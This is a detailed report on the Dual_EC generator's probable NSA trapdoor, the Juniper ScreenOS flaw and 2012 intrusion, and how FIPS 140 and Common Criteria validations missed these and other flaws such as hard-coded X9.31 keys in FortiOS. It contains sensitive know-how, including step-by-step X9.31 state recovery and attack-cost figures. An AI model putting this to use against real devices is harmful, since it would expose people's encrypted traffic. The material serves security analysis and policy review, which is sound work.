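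Dual_EC was also included in an international standard, which ISO published in 2005. In 2003, ISO had a draft on random number generation that most voting countries had approved. The US delegation objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement, which included Dual_EC with the same P and Q. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs this episode from the committee's papers.

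Dual_EC was an odd choice for a standard because, even with every known optimisation, it runs about a hundred times slower than the other three generators. Its supporters argued that its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem, and at a NIST workshop in July 2004 Don Johnson of the company Entrust said this gave "increased assurance". NIST was in a poor position to judge. In an internal draft, Kelsey asked for "one of the NSA guys" to check the passage on Dual_EC, because it was at the limit of his competence.

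Outsiders first objected to a bias in the output. Because the generator drops so few bits, some outputs are slightly more likely than others. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent NIST a paper showing that the bias was worse than Johnson's workshop slides had suggested. He thought its practical effect was modest, but still unacceptable in a generator whose appeal was its mathematical foundation. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, at Eindhoven, improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

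Dropping more bits would have removed the bias and also disabled the trapdoor. The NSA told NIST that the fix wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted this. That account comes from Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, in an expert report attached to an outside review of the affair, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

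The drafters also knew about the possible trapdoor. In October 2004, Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". The attack requires a private key of that kind. A public procedure could have generated Q without anyone knowing d, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

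In January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that described the trapdoor, how to use it for deliberate access to keys, and how to avoid it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same attack to the X9 committee that year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to be eligible for FIPS validation. It added that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

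NIST responded by adding an appendix on how to generate other points, but advised readers to use the ones supplied. Its staff later told the review that they had thought a backdoor unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm as specified. Brown mentioned the problem again in a March 2006 paper, and his patent application became public that July, a month after NIST published SP 800-90, but hardly anyone noticed. Brown wrote in 2014 that he had expected publicity to make NIST withdraw the default points.

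Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow publicized the attack in August 2007 in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They stated in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier published *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST wrote back to him that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it after that.

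### Why vendors built it in

Vendors that wanted a FIPS 140 validation could choose any of the four generators in SP 800-90. Some vendors still included Dual_EC, and RSA Security made it the default in BSAFE, a software library that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the preferred or default generator.

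RSA defended its use of Dual_EC partly by citing certification. Art Coviello, its executive chairman, said in February 2014 that RSA's market for encryption tools had shrunk largely to the federal government and its suppliers, and that making Dual_EC the default let RSA "meet government certification requirements". That explains why RSA needed an approved generator, but not why it chose the slowest one. Any of the others would also have met the requirements, as the cryptographer Matthew Green had pointed out in *RSA warns developers not to use RSA products* (2013), and BSAFE included some of them. RSA had also argued that elliptic curves promised to avoid weaknesses in older generators, and that Dual_EC was an accepted standard under public scrutiny. Green replied that all of the scrutiny had been damning. He later wrote in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that RSA "sort of denies"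 having taken money to put in a backdoor.

OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web relies on, included Dual_EC because a sponsor had asked for everything in the standard, Steve Marquess explained in a December 2013 notice from the project. A validation took about a year on average, and the project had to wait years between them, so it packed as much as possible into each one. Marquess and his colleagues knew that Dual_EC had a dubious reputation, and they left it switched off by default.

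Counts of the validated implementations vary. NIST told the 2014 review that over 50 validated modules implemented Dual_EC, but added that this did not show wide use. On his cr.yp.to blog (2014), Daniel Bernstein counted 73 validation certificates for implementations between July 2008 and March 2014, a period that ends six months after NIST advised people to stop using it. *Exploitability in TLS*, a page on Project Bullrun's website about the affair, refers to hundreds of certified implementations. The figures probably measure different things, since several modules can share one algorithm certificate and vendors often revalidate the same code under their own names. NIST's figure is the safest for modules, but it covers modules that contained the code, many of which may never have run it.

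Validation required the standard's own P and Q. Although the appendix appears to offer a free choice, SP 800-90 states elsewhere that applications needing FIPS 140-2 certification "shall" use the listed curves and points, and NIST's algorithm tests used no others. OpenSSL's developers found the text unclear and asked their laboratory, which told them they had to use the standard points. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, also warned that generating one's own parameters was incompatible with the FIPS specifications.

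The rule was already in the June 2004 draft of the banking standard, and the drafters left it unchanged when they added the appendix. A vendor that wanted a safe Q therefore could not also get a certificate. Kelsey said in 2015 that nobody seemed ever to have used the official procedure for generating safe points. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes how Juniper's ScreenOS contained Juniper's own Q, but that did not make it safe.

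### What an attack on real traffic would cost

A trapdoor in a generator is useful only if products reveal enough of the generator's output. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that critics underestimated how hard this output was to get. He had challenged them to generate their own parameters and show a working attack, and said that no one had done so.

Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had published one the month before. They studied TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in four libraries: the C and Java versions of BSAFE, OpenSSL, and Microsoft's SChannel, which is part of Windows. No outsider knows d for the standard points, so they put a new Q with a known d into each library. They then recorded connections to a server that used the library and tried to recover the keys. OpenSSL's Dual_EC code could not run, so they repaired it first.

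When a TLS connection opens, the server sends 28 random bytes and usually a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, all unencrypted. It draws its secret key for the connection from the same generator. The difficulty of the attack depends on how many consecutive bytes of the generator's output an attacker can see and the order in which the library draws them.

| Library | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time, 16-processor cluster | Average time, one desktop-class processor |
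|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 missing bits, at 30 possible positions | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 missing bits | 64 minutes | 11 hours |
| SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | 32 missing bits | 63 minutes | 10 hours |
| SChannel, from a single connection | 16 missing bits and part of the session identifier | 3 hours | 29 hours |
| OpenSSL (repaired), process number and counter known | 16 missing bits and the clock's microseconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
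| OpenSSL (repaired), only the counter known | The same, plus the process number | 83 minutes | 12 hours |

The C version of BSAFE is the easiest target because it saves unused random bytes for the next request, so the identifier and the 28 random bytes together always contain one complete output. OpenSSL can be the hardest because it mixes the time, a counter and a process number into the state at each request, and every unknown bit of the counter doubles the 83-minute attack time. Apart from such cases, the paper's estimate of the electricity cost for one attack is between $0.00001 and $1.

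The attacker only has to listen, and can break recorded connections years later. Some servers also prove their identity with a signature algorithm that needs a secret nonce. An attacker who breaks one connection to such a server learns its long-term signing key and can then impersonate it.

This experiment meets George's challenge, but it does not show that anyone attacked real users. The Java version of BSAFE leaves a distinctive mark in its session identifiers, and when the researchers scanned the internet for that mark, they found it on only a few hundred servers among millions. The scan would have missed BSAFE inside other equipment or on other network ports.

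They also found code in BSAFE for a TLS extension called Extended Random, which makes each side send more random bytes unencrypted. An NSA employee co-wrote the proposal for the extension in 2008, at the Defense Department's request. In the Java version, it would have reduced the number of candidates an attacker had to try from about 2^31 to 2^15. RSA had disabled the extension in the copies they examined, and they had no evidence that a version with it enabled ever shipped.

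### The 2013 reports and the question of intent

On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described SIGINT Enabling, a programme with a budget of about $250 million a year to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. Within days NIST strongly recommended against using Dual_EC. It issued a draft without the algorithm in April 2014 and completed the withdrawal on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

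Much of this account comes from documents or NIST's own statements. The NSA supplied the algorithm and the points, discouraged a public method of choosing Q, and argued against the change that would have disabled the trapdoor. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the attack by April 2005, because the US patent office had sent Certicom's application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review. But d has never become public, and the claim that the NSA kept it is an inference from these facts and the newspapers' description of the memos.

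The motive for a March 2007 revision of the standard is less clear. In the 2006 version, a device that mixed extra data into the state at each request often defeated the attack by accident. The revision added one more state update at the end of each request, which made the attack work again. The official purpose was to protect past outputs if someone stole the current state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests, only as a theory, that the NSA noticed the problem and persuaded NIST to repair the trapdoor. The timing is consistent with this, but no published record shows who asked for the change or why.

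In 2014, George gave an innocent explanation, saying that the NSA wanted Dual_EC for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so slow, and was happy for others to choose their own parameters. But the validation rule prevented others from choosing their own parameters, and Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on the rule.

The experts on NIST's review panel disagreed as well. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined the algorithm, and blamed a poor process. Felten's view seems better supported. The NSA may have wanted to keep its own Q because of equipment already in use, but that would not explain why it stopped Johnson from discussing how to generate another.

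### The 2014 review of NIST

NIST's director asked the agency's advisory committee to investigate in February 2014, and the committee recruited seven outside experts. NIST's staff admitted to the experts that they had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Felten, one of the experts, added that the agency had no elliptic-curve experts on its staff at the time. He thought it could have settled the matter easily by choosing a new Q at random in public.

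In July, the committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly, use public competitions where appropriate, and become able to reject the NSA's advice. US law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee asked NIST's management to seek changes wherever that requirement hindered its work.

NIST adopted new procedures and completed them in March 2016. Kelsey's 2015 slides describe the main changes. NIST would name NSA employees as authors of documents they had co-written, instead of only thanking them in the acknowledgements as before. It would respond publicly to every public comment, and it would not consider an NSA algorithm without public analysis. Kelsey doubted that such rules were enough to prevent another Dual_EC. He thought it mattered more to have independent expertise and staff who accepted that well-funded attackers target standards bodies.

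### What the tests could have caught

The review looked at how NIST writes standards, but the laboratories' tests also had problems. OpenSSL's Dual_EC code could not run in normal use, yet it passed NIST's algorithm tests several hundred times, during the original validation and many later ones.

The failure came from a check that FIPS 140-2 required. A module had to compare each block of random output with the previous one, in case the generator got stuck. The first block has nothing before it, so OpenSSL's code generated an extra block and used it only for comparison. The programmers forgot to update the generator's state after producing that block. With the extra data that OpenSSL normally supplies, the module reported a stuck generator and shut it down at once.

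The algorithm tests never ran this code path. Discarding the first block would have made the output differ from the expected answers, so the developers ran the tests in a special mode that skipped the step. Marquess said the testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems". One added line would have fixed the bug, but changing a validated module meant expensive retesting, and by then nobody wanted Dual_EC. Marquess took the bug as proof that no one had been using OpenSSL's version, though he acknowledged that a company that had rebranded the module could have fixed it quietly.

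Microsoft's validated library had a less visible defect. It computed the extra state update from the 2007 revision and then ignored the result, apparently by mistake. So at least two validated implementations did not work as the standard described. Better tests could catch both errors, for instance by running each module the way customers do.

No improvement of that kind would have exposed the trapdoor, because the laboratory takes its expected answers from the standard, so a product that correctly implements a flawed standard passes. With Dual_EC, the test would also have rejected a fix, because a product that replaced Q with a point of known origin would have produced different numbers.

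## How did Juniper's ScreenOS pass validation when its approved generator never ran?

ScreenOS passed because the laboratories confirmed that its approved pseudorandom generator worked, but not that the product used it. ScreenOS was the operating system of Juniper Networks' NetScreen and SSG devices, which combined a firewall with a VPN. A programming error made the devices skip the approved generator, X9.31, and use the raw output of Dual_EC instead. As a result, anyone who knew the secret number d corresponding to Dual_EC's constant Q could decrypt customers' VPN traffic.

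Juniper introduced this design in 2008 and has never fully explained it in public. Two FIPS 140 laboratories then missed the error. In 2012 an intruder replaced Q, but the laboratories can't be blamed for that because they validated earlier releases.

### The loop that never ran

Juniper has not published its source code, so Checkoway and colleagues decompiled ScreenOS, turning the shipped program back into readable code. Decompiling preserves what the code does but not the original names, so the function names below are the researchers' own.

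Juniper's design chained two generators. Whenever the device needed random bytes, Dual_EC would produce 32. X9.31, which makes its output with an encryption algorithm, would take 8 of those bytes as its seed and the other 24 as its key, then generate 32 new bytes, 8 at a time, for the rest of the system. This should have made a trapdoor in Dual_EC useless, because the known attack needs Dual_EC's own output, which X9.31 would have scrambled.

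The main function, `prng_generate`, sets a counter to 0 and calls `prng_reseed` to get a new seed and key. It then enters a loop that should run X9.31 while the counter is 31 or less, adding 8 to the counter after each block. The loop would run four times if the counter were still 0. But `prng_reseed` uses the same counter to track its position while copying bytes and leaves it at 32, so the loop never runs.

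| Step | Counter afterwards | Contents of the 32-byte output buffer |
|---|---|---|
| `prng_generate` starts | 0 | Old data |
| `prng_reseed` runs Dual_EC | 0 | Dual_EC output |
| `prng_reseed` copies 8 bytes to X9.31's seed | 8 | Dual_EC output |
| `prng_reseed` copies 24 bytes to X9.31's key | 32 | Dual_EC output |
| The loop finds the counter above 31 and stops before running X9.31 | 32 | Dual_EC output |
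| Another part of ScreenOS reads the buffer | 32 | Dual_EC output |

The error stayed hidden because the two functions also share the output buffer, so callers received fresh bytes that looked random. If `prng_reseed` had put the Dual_EC bytes somewhere else, the skipped loop would have left old data in the buffer, and somebody would probably have noticed the device returning the same bytes again and again.

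The security researcher Willem Pinckaers first pointed out the shared counter publicly in December 2015. Several experienced researchers had already read the routine and missed the bug, even though they knew it probably contained one. Someone reading the loop on its own would conclude that X9.31 runs every time.

An undocumented command could turn off the reseeding, which let X9.31 run. This created a different weakness. The last Dual_EC output before the switch contained X9.31's seed and key, so an attacker who saw that output could predict what X9.31 generated afterward.

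### Five changes in one release

ScreenOS 6.1 used X9.31 alone and reseeded it from system entropy every 10,000 calls. In October 2008, Juniper released version 6.2, which changed the generator and the VPN code.

The VPN code sends some of the generator's output over the network. To open a connection, two devices run a protocol called Internet Key Exchange (IKE). Each device picks a fresh secret number and sends a public value computed from it, along with a nonce. Each then uses a method called Diffie–Hellman to combine its secret number with the other's public value. Both arrive at the same shared secret, from which they derive their keys. An eavesdropper who learns either secret number can compute the shared secret too. ScreenOS used the same generator to produce its nonces and its secret numbers.

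| Change in version 6.2 | Version 6.1 | What it gave an attacker who knew d |
|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC, with Juniper's own Q, seeds X9.31 | System entropy seeds X9.31 | A generator with a usable trapdoor |
| Reseeding at every request | Reseeding every 10,000 calls | Dual_EC output at every request |
| The two functions share a counter and a buffer | Each call has its own counter and buffer | Raw Dual_EC output, because X9.31 never runs |
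| 32-byte nonces | 20-byte nonces | Enough of one output to recover the generator's state |
| A queue of nonces made in advance | A queue of secret numbers only | A way to decrypt most connections from their own traffic alone |

The attack that Checkoway and colleagues describe needs all of the first four changes. The nonce queue isn't essential, but it makes the attack much more practical.

With a 20-byte nonce, an attacker would have had to guess 12 bytes (96 bits) of the x-coordinate, which is infeasible. A 32-byte nonce leaves only the usual 16 bits to guess and includes two bytes of the next output, which the attacker can use to check each guess. The IKE standard allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes. Checkoway and colleagues cite an internet-wide scan in which most devices used 20-byte nonces, and they know of no cryptographic benefit from longer ones.

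The queue affects the order in which the device generates its numbers, which matters because an attacker who recovers Dual_EC's state can compute later outputs but not earlier ones. A nonce therefore exposes a secret number only if the device generated the nonce first. ScreenOS generated both in advance and filled the nonce queue first, although the code that assembles an IKE message suggests the opposite order by writing the public value before the nonce. On a device with a single VPN configuration, the first four values after startup became nonces and the next two became secret numbers. The first connection used value 1 as its nonce and value 5 as its secret number, so an eavesdropper who saw value 1 could calculate value 5.

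Without this ordering, an attacker would have had to record an earlier connection to the same device. That is easy for someone with a tap near the device, but not for someone watching a single remote user. The order could still reverse if many connections opened at once and emptied the queues.

Some of these changes have plausible innocent explanations. In a test by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*), Dual_EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31, so it made sense to prepare nonces in advance. The new nonce length matched the 32 bytes the generator now produced per request. The shared counter is harder to explain because version 6.1 had a private one that worked, though a careless programmer could have made that mistake. It is suspicious that one release contained everything the attack needed, but the code can't show whether anyone intended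 it.

It also cannot show whether anyone knew d for Juniper's Q. Juniper has never described how it generated its Q, and it does not appear to have followed the method NIST recommended for making a safe one. The 2008 design may therefore have been a backdoor.

### The decryption test

Checkoway and colleagues tested the attack on an SSG 550M they had bought. They generated their own Q with a known d and put it into ScreenOS 6.3.0r12. They also had to change the expected result of Dual_EC's known-answer test and a checksum in the firmware file. The device accepted the altered firmware because nobody had installed the certificate that makes it check Juniper's signature.

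The researchers set up three VPN gateways on the device. Two used the first version of IKE, one with a shared password and the other with a signing certificate. The third used IKEv2 with a shared password. They connected to each gateway with a free VPN program, recorded the traffic and decrypted each connection using only the packets from that connection.

The shared password gave some protection under IKEv1, which mixes it into the keys. The researchers used a password they already knew. A real attacker would have had to guess it, which is often easy because many VPN passwords are weak. IKEv2 doesn't mix the password into the keys, so even a strong one would not have helped. IKEv1 also has a rarely discussed option that encrypts the nonces, which would have stopped the attack.

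### The 2012 intrusion

By August 2012, someone had gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The new point first appeared in ScreenOS 6.3.0r12 that month and in 6.2.0r15 in September. The intruder changed only the x-coordinate of Q and the answer that Dual_EC's self-test expected, so the self-test still passed.

The intruder had altered the source code, so Juniper distributed the new Q in its official releases. Checking the firmware's signature would not have protected customers, because a signature only shows that a file came from Juniper. Anyone who knew d for Juniper's original Q could no longer decrypt traffic from these releases, while the intruder presumably could.

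In a second unauthorized change, apparently unrelated, someone added a hard-coded password that gave administrator access to anyone who logged in with it remotely. The password first appeared in version 6.3.0r17, in April 2013.

In October 2013, after NIST had advised against using Dual_EC, Juniper published a support article saying that ScreenOS used its own points instead of NIST's and processed the output with X9.31. But by then the current releases contained the intruder's Q, and X9.31 had not run in the default configuration since 2008.

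On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS. It released patches for both problems and warned that customers could not tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. Its first fix for the VPN problem only restored the old Q. Dual_EC stayed in place and X9.31 still didn't run, so anyone who knew d for the old Q could have resumed decrypting traffic. After press coverage of the researchers' findings, Juniper promised in January 2016 to remove Dual_EC in the first half of the year.

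### Who was responsible?

Juniper gave no further details when Congress held a hearing on the incident, or when researchers questioned its chief security officer. In June 2020, Senator Ron Wyden and other members of Congress wrote to the company to ask what its investigation had found. That October, Reuters reported that Juniper had told lawmakers an unnamed national government had converted the NSA's mechanism to its own use. Reuters also reported that Juniper had told a researcher in 2016 that it added Dual_EC because of a "customer requirement".

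Bloomberg reported in September 2021 that the customer was the US Defense Department, and that the department had tied some contracts to the use of Dual_EC. It attributed the 2012 change to APT5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people and an internal document, so its account is less certain than Juniper's statement to lawmakers. A contract requirement would explain why ScreenOS contained Dual_EC, but not why X9.31 never ran or how Juniper chose its Q.

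### Which versions did the certificates cover?

ScreenOS went through both certification systems twice after the 2008 redesign. The table lists the FIPS 140 certificates for one model, the SSG 140, and the Common Criteria certificates, each of which covered eleven models.

| Date | Certificate | ScreenOS release | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | FIPS 140-2, level 2 | 6.2.0, then 6.2.0r3 from January 2010 | InfoGard |
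| March 2010 | Common Criteria, EAL4+ | 6.2.0r3 and 6.2.0r3a | SAIC |
| May 2012 | FIPS 140-2, level 2 | 6.3.0r6 | ICSA |
| June 2012 | Common Criteria, EAL2+ | 6.3.0r6 | SAIC |

Six other FIPS 140 certificates cover the same releases on other models. *Certificate 1730*, NIST's record as copied on Cryptsoft's website, covers the model that the researchers later used in their decryption test. The latest of these validations date from 27 July 2012 and also cover ScreenOS 6.3.0r6.

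None of the ten certificates covers a release with the intruder's Q, which first appeared in 6.3.0r12. Customers received it by updating past the validated releases. But every certificate covers a release with the X9.31 error, which was present throughout the 6.2 and 6.3 series.

### The security policy and the code

These FIPS 140 certificates covered the entire device, including the faulty code. Juniper Networks' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2012) for the SSG 140 with ScreenOS 6.3.0r6 states that X9.31 generates the keys for VPN connections and the secret numbers for Diffie–Hellman, but the decompiled code shows that Dual_EC generated them.

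The policy also gives "entropy gathered from a variety of internal sources" as the origin of X9.31's seed and key. That fits version 6.1, but from version 6.2 onwards Dual_EC supplied both. Juniper might have meant that internal entropy sources set Dual_EC's initial state, but the policy doesn't mention Dual_EC, either in its lists of approved and non-approved algorithms or among its self-tests. ScreenOS did have a Dual_EC self-test, and the intruder had to change its answer a few months later.

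Checkoway and colleagues were surprised that Juniper had not sought validation for Dual_EC. Juniper probably did not seek it because validated versions had to use the standard Q. Juniper could still get a certificate by presenting X9.31 as the generator that made the keys.

Every test listed in the policy could pass, or simply not happen, while the device skipped X9.31:

- The known-answer tests, in the laboratory and at startup, ran X9.31 directly, so they did not depend on the faulty loop.
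- The statistical tests looked for obvious patterns, such as too many ones or long runs of the same bit. Dual_EC's bias is far too small for them to detect.
- The policy promises a check for repeated output every time the device uses a random number generator. In the decompiled code, the check on X9.31 sits inside the loop, so the device skipped the check along with the generator.

FIPS mode, the configuration that the certificates cover, doesn't seem to have helped. According to the policy, turning it on disables ports and weaker algorithms, among other changes, but none of the listed changes affects how the generators work together.

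The laboratories also had to review the source code. InfoGard had it in 2009 and ICSA in 2012, and neither reported that X9.31 never ran. This is easier to understand given that the researchers themselves had difficulty with the routine. But unlike the researchers, a laboratory could ask Juniper for a version that recorded each call to X9.31, and in normal use that record would have been empty.

Another error was visible to outsiders in the nonces ScreenOS produced. When Dual_EC generated a number that began with a zero byte, ScreenOS dropped the zero, so the 1st and 31st bytes of a nonce were never zero. About one in 128 truly random nonces would have a zero in at least one of those positions, and a run of 600 without any would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Anyone who thought to check those two bytes in a few hundred nonces could therefore have discovered that they did not come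 from a working X9.31 generator. Checkoway and colleagues also fault the laboratory for missing this defect.

### The Common Criteria evaluations

The 2010 evaluation, at EAL4, was the more demanding of the two. It began in December 2007, ten months before Juniper released version 6.2. The certificate also included extra requirements from higher levels, one of which was "minimally complex internals", according to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Juniper Networks Security Appliances* (2010). The generator's code hardly fits that description, because one function relies on a counter that another changes as a side effect.

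The validation report lists intentional and unintentional programming errors among the threats the product was meant to counter, but its section on cryptography is a single sentence stating that the devices are FIPS 140-2 validated. The evaluators ran 374 test cases across five models and added functional tests of their own, all on administrators' accounts, roles and logins. They also searched public sources and found five vulnerabilities in earlier versions of ScreenOS, none of which applied to the evaluated release.

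Some of the planned vulnerability analysis was missing. *Juniper Networks Security Appliances Security Target* (2010), prepared for Juniper by SAIC, the evaluating company, states that the product met two US protection profiles except for two requirements. One was AVA_VAN.4, a more demanding vulnerability analysis. The other was labelled AVA_CCA, the standard's old abbreviation for covert channel analysis, a search for hidden ways that information can leak out. A footnote says the testing for both was "pending completion by NSA". The validation report, published three weeks later, lists the weaker AVA_VAN.3 and no protection profile. A search for leaks in the cryptography might have led someone to ask where the nonces came from, but it could easily have missed the error.

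The 2012 evaluation had less chance of finding the flaw. At EAL2, evaluators did not need the source code, and the security target assumed a low threat of attackers looking for exploitable flaws. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Juniper Networks Security Appliances* (2012) records a test of encryption in VPN sessions. Such a test can confirm that the device encrypts traffic correctly, but it would give the same result if an outsider could predict the key.

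The Common Criteria reports relied on the FIPS 140 validation for the cryptography, but the FIPS 140 laboratories tested the X9.31 generator without confirming that the VPN used it.

By February 2016, two months after Juniper's announcement, the CMVP had moved every ScreenOS certificate to its historical list because the X9.31 generator had lost its approval on 1 January, not because of the error or the intrusion. NIST's *Certificate #1652*, for two of the smaller models, attributes the change to a general transition in the rules on random number generators.

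## Why were products with hard-coded keys and other simple errors validated?

Some of these products passed because no standard forbade the error, and others because the error was outside what the certificate covered. Most of the errors were simpler than the one in ScreenOS. Several vendors had described their errors in the public security policies that the laboratories and the CMVP reviewed. The table shows where a reviewer could have noticed each error.

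| Products | Error | Where it was visible | Did the standard forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a fixed X9.31 key | One generator key for the life of the device | Usually the public security policy; also the source code | No |
| Taiwanese identity cards | A noise source that got stuck, with the checks on it switched off | The keys themselves; the vendor had also disclosed that the checks could be off | Only in FIPS mode |
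| Encrypted USB drives | The same message unlocks every drive of a type | The PC program and the messages it sent | Unclear, because the validation did not cover the PC program |
| YubiKey FIPS series | Leftover test data used as random numbers | The source code, and the first output after each start | Yes |
| Libraries with CTR_DRBG | The generator's key leaks through a side channel | The source code | No |

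### How a known key breaks X9.31

X9.31, the generator that ScreenOS was supposed to use, dates back to a 1985 banking standard. It relies on a block cipher, which encrypts one fixed-size block of data at a time (16 bytes for the cipher AES). The generator has a secret state V, which changes after every block of output, and a secret key K, which never changes. It also reads the clock.

Let E stand for encryption with K, and ⊕ for combining two blocks bit by bit so that combining with the same block again undoes it. At time T, the generator makes three calculations:

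- I = E(T)
- output R = E(I ⊕ V)
- next state = E(R ⊕ I)

Someone who knows K can recover the state from two consecutive outputs and a rough idea of when the device produced them:

1. The attacker guesses the time of the first output and computes I.
2. The attacker combines I with the first output and encrypts the result, which gives the next state if the guess was right.
3. The attacker guesses the time of the second output and computes what that output should be.
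4. If the answer matches the real second output, both guesses were almost certainly right. If not, the attacker tries other times.

One output isn't enough, because every guessed time gives a possible state and the attacker can't tell which is correct. With the right state, the attacker can compute each later output by guessing one new time. Anyone with the key can also run a block cipher in reverse, so the attacker can recover earlier outputs too, which is impossible with Dual_EC. Only the holder of d can exploit Dual_EC, but anyone who extracts a fixed X9.31 key from one device can use it against every device with the same key.

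*Cryptanalytic Attacks on Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Kelsey, Schneier, Wagner and Hall) described this weakness in 1998, but the design stayed on the FIPS 140-2 list until January 2016, even though NIST had deprecated it in 2011, apparently without giving a reason. *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) found that no official description of the algorithm explained how to make K. NIST's specification required only that K "be a 128 bit key" (or a longer one) and be reserved for generating random numbers, so a vendor who put the same key in every device broke no rule.

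Vendors also kept submitting products that used X9.31 or its older relatives long after SP 800-90 offered better generators. The older group received 47% of the validation certificates issued for the two groups between 2008 and 2016. Kelsey told Cohney and colleagues that one of the first things he did at NIST was remove the old designs from the drafts of SP 800-90. He was surprised to learn in 2016 that people still used them.

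### What vendors wrote about their keys

Cohney and colleagues read the security policies on the CMVP's website to look for fixed keys. NIST's records listed 2,516 certificates for products that had implemented X9.31. In July 2017, 997 of them still showed current support, and 682 of those, from 288 vendors, covered random number generation.

The researchers sorted the vendors by what their policies disclosed about K:

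- 127 vendors did not mention how the device got its key.
- 149 described a safe practice, most often making a new key at each start from the operating system's own random number generator.
- 12 vendors, with 40 product lines between them, described a single key for the lifetime of the device.

Some of the 12 were explicit that the key was hard-coded. Cisco's policy for its Aironet wireless equipment described the key as "statically stored in the code", Vocera's described it as "Hard-coded in the module", and BeCrypt's as "Compiled into binary".

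The count of 12 could be too high or too low. Neopost's policy for its postal devices said the factory entered the key into tamper-protected memory. If each device got a different key, an attacker would have to break into them one at a time. But some of the 127 silent vendors may also have used fixed keys, and a reassuring policy could be wrong. The researchers cited Juniper's policy for the SSG 140 as an example of safe practice, although ScreenOS did not work as described.

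The laboratories had less excuse for passing these products than for passing ScreenOS, because finding the flaw required no decompiling. One explanation is that FIPS 140 reviewers compare the code with the policy, and a fixed key in the code matches a policy that declares one. The tests could not reveal the problem either. A known-answer test supplies its own key instead of using the hard-coded one. The output also passes statistical tests, because the state V is still random, which makes the output look random and differ after every start.

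Cohney and colleagues think the laboratories should have recognised a weakness that was already publicly documented. NIST told them that the skills and workload of laboratory staff were part of the problem, along with conflicts of interest.

### Decrypting FortiOS connections

The researchers could get the software of only one of the 12 vendors, Fortinet, which makes firewalls and VPN gateways. Fortinet's policy for version 4 of its operating system, FortiOS, described the X9.31 key as "generated external to the module". When the researchers took apart the software from a FortiGate 100D firewall and from a version for virtual machines, they found the same key in both. NIST had published this key in its test vectors, the examples for its known-answer tests of X9.31. Perhaps a programmer copied it to get the tests to pass and never replaced it.

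FortiOS exposed enough of its generator's output for an attack. When it opened a VPN connection with IKEv2, it sent an 8-byte identifier and then a 16-byte nonce, both unencrypted and taken directly from the generator. It used the next two blocks as its secret number for Diffie–Hellman. The identifier revealed only half of the first block, so the researchers worked backwards from the nonce and checked the result against that half.

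The clock counted microseconds, so the researchers had to guess the microsecond of each output. They allowed about two million possibilities for the first output, enough to cover one second. The second followed about 145 microseconds later with little variation, which left about 32 possibilities. That makes some 67 million combinations, and a 12-core server found the right one in under a second. To find the secret number, they had to try roughly 8,000 more combinations. This took longer, an average of 3.9 seconds, because each attempt had to go through a special chip in the firewall. The researchers then decrypted traffic to their own device. On their website, *The DUHK Attack* (for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys"), Cohney, Heninger and Green give a longer time of about four minutes on a modern computer.

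In April 2017 they scanned the internet for vulnerable devices:

| Group of web servers | Number | Generator state recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an encrypted connection | 29,709,242 | Not attempted on all |
| Showed Fortinet's default certificate | 114,172 | 23,517 |
| Matched a known FortiOS 4 version | 2,336 | 2,265 |

The researchers counted more than 25,000 vulnerable devices across the last two groups, which overlap. They could see only devices whose administration page was open to the internet, which is not the default, so the real number was probably much higher.

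Recovering the state did not always let an attacker decrypt the traffic. FortiOS reused one Diffie–Hellman secret for all web connections until the server restarted, so an attacker could not compute it directly from the nonce of a new web connection. VPN connections lacked this protection, but few gateways respond to unknown clients. In each of two scans, the researchers recovered the VPN secrets of seven devices. They attacked only connections they had opened themselves and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

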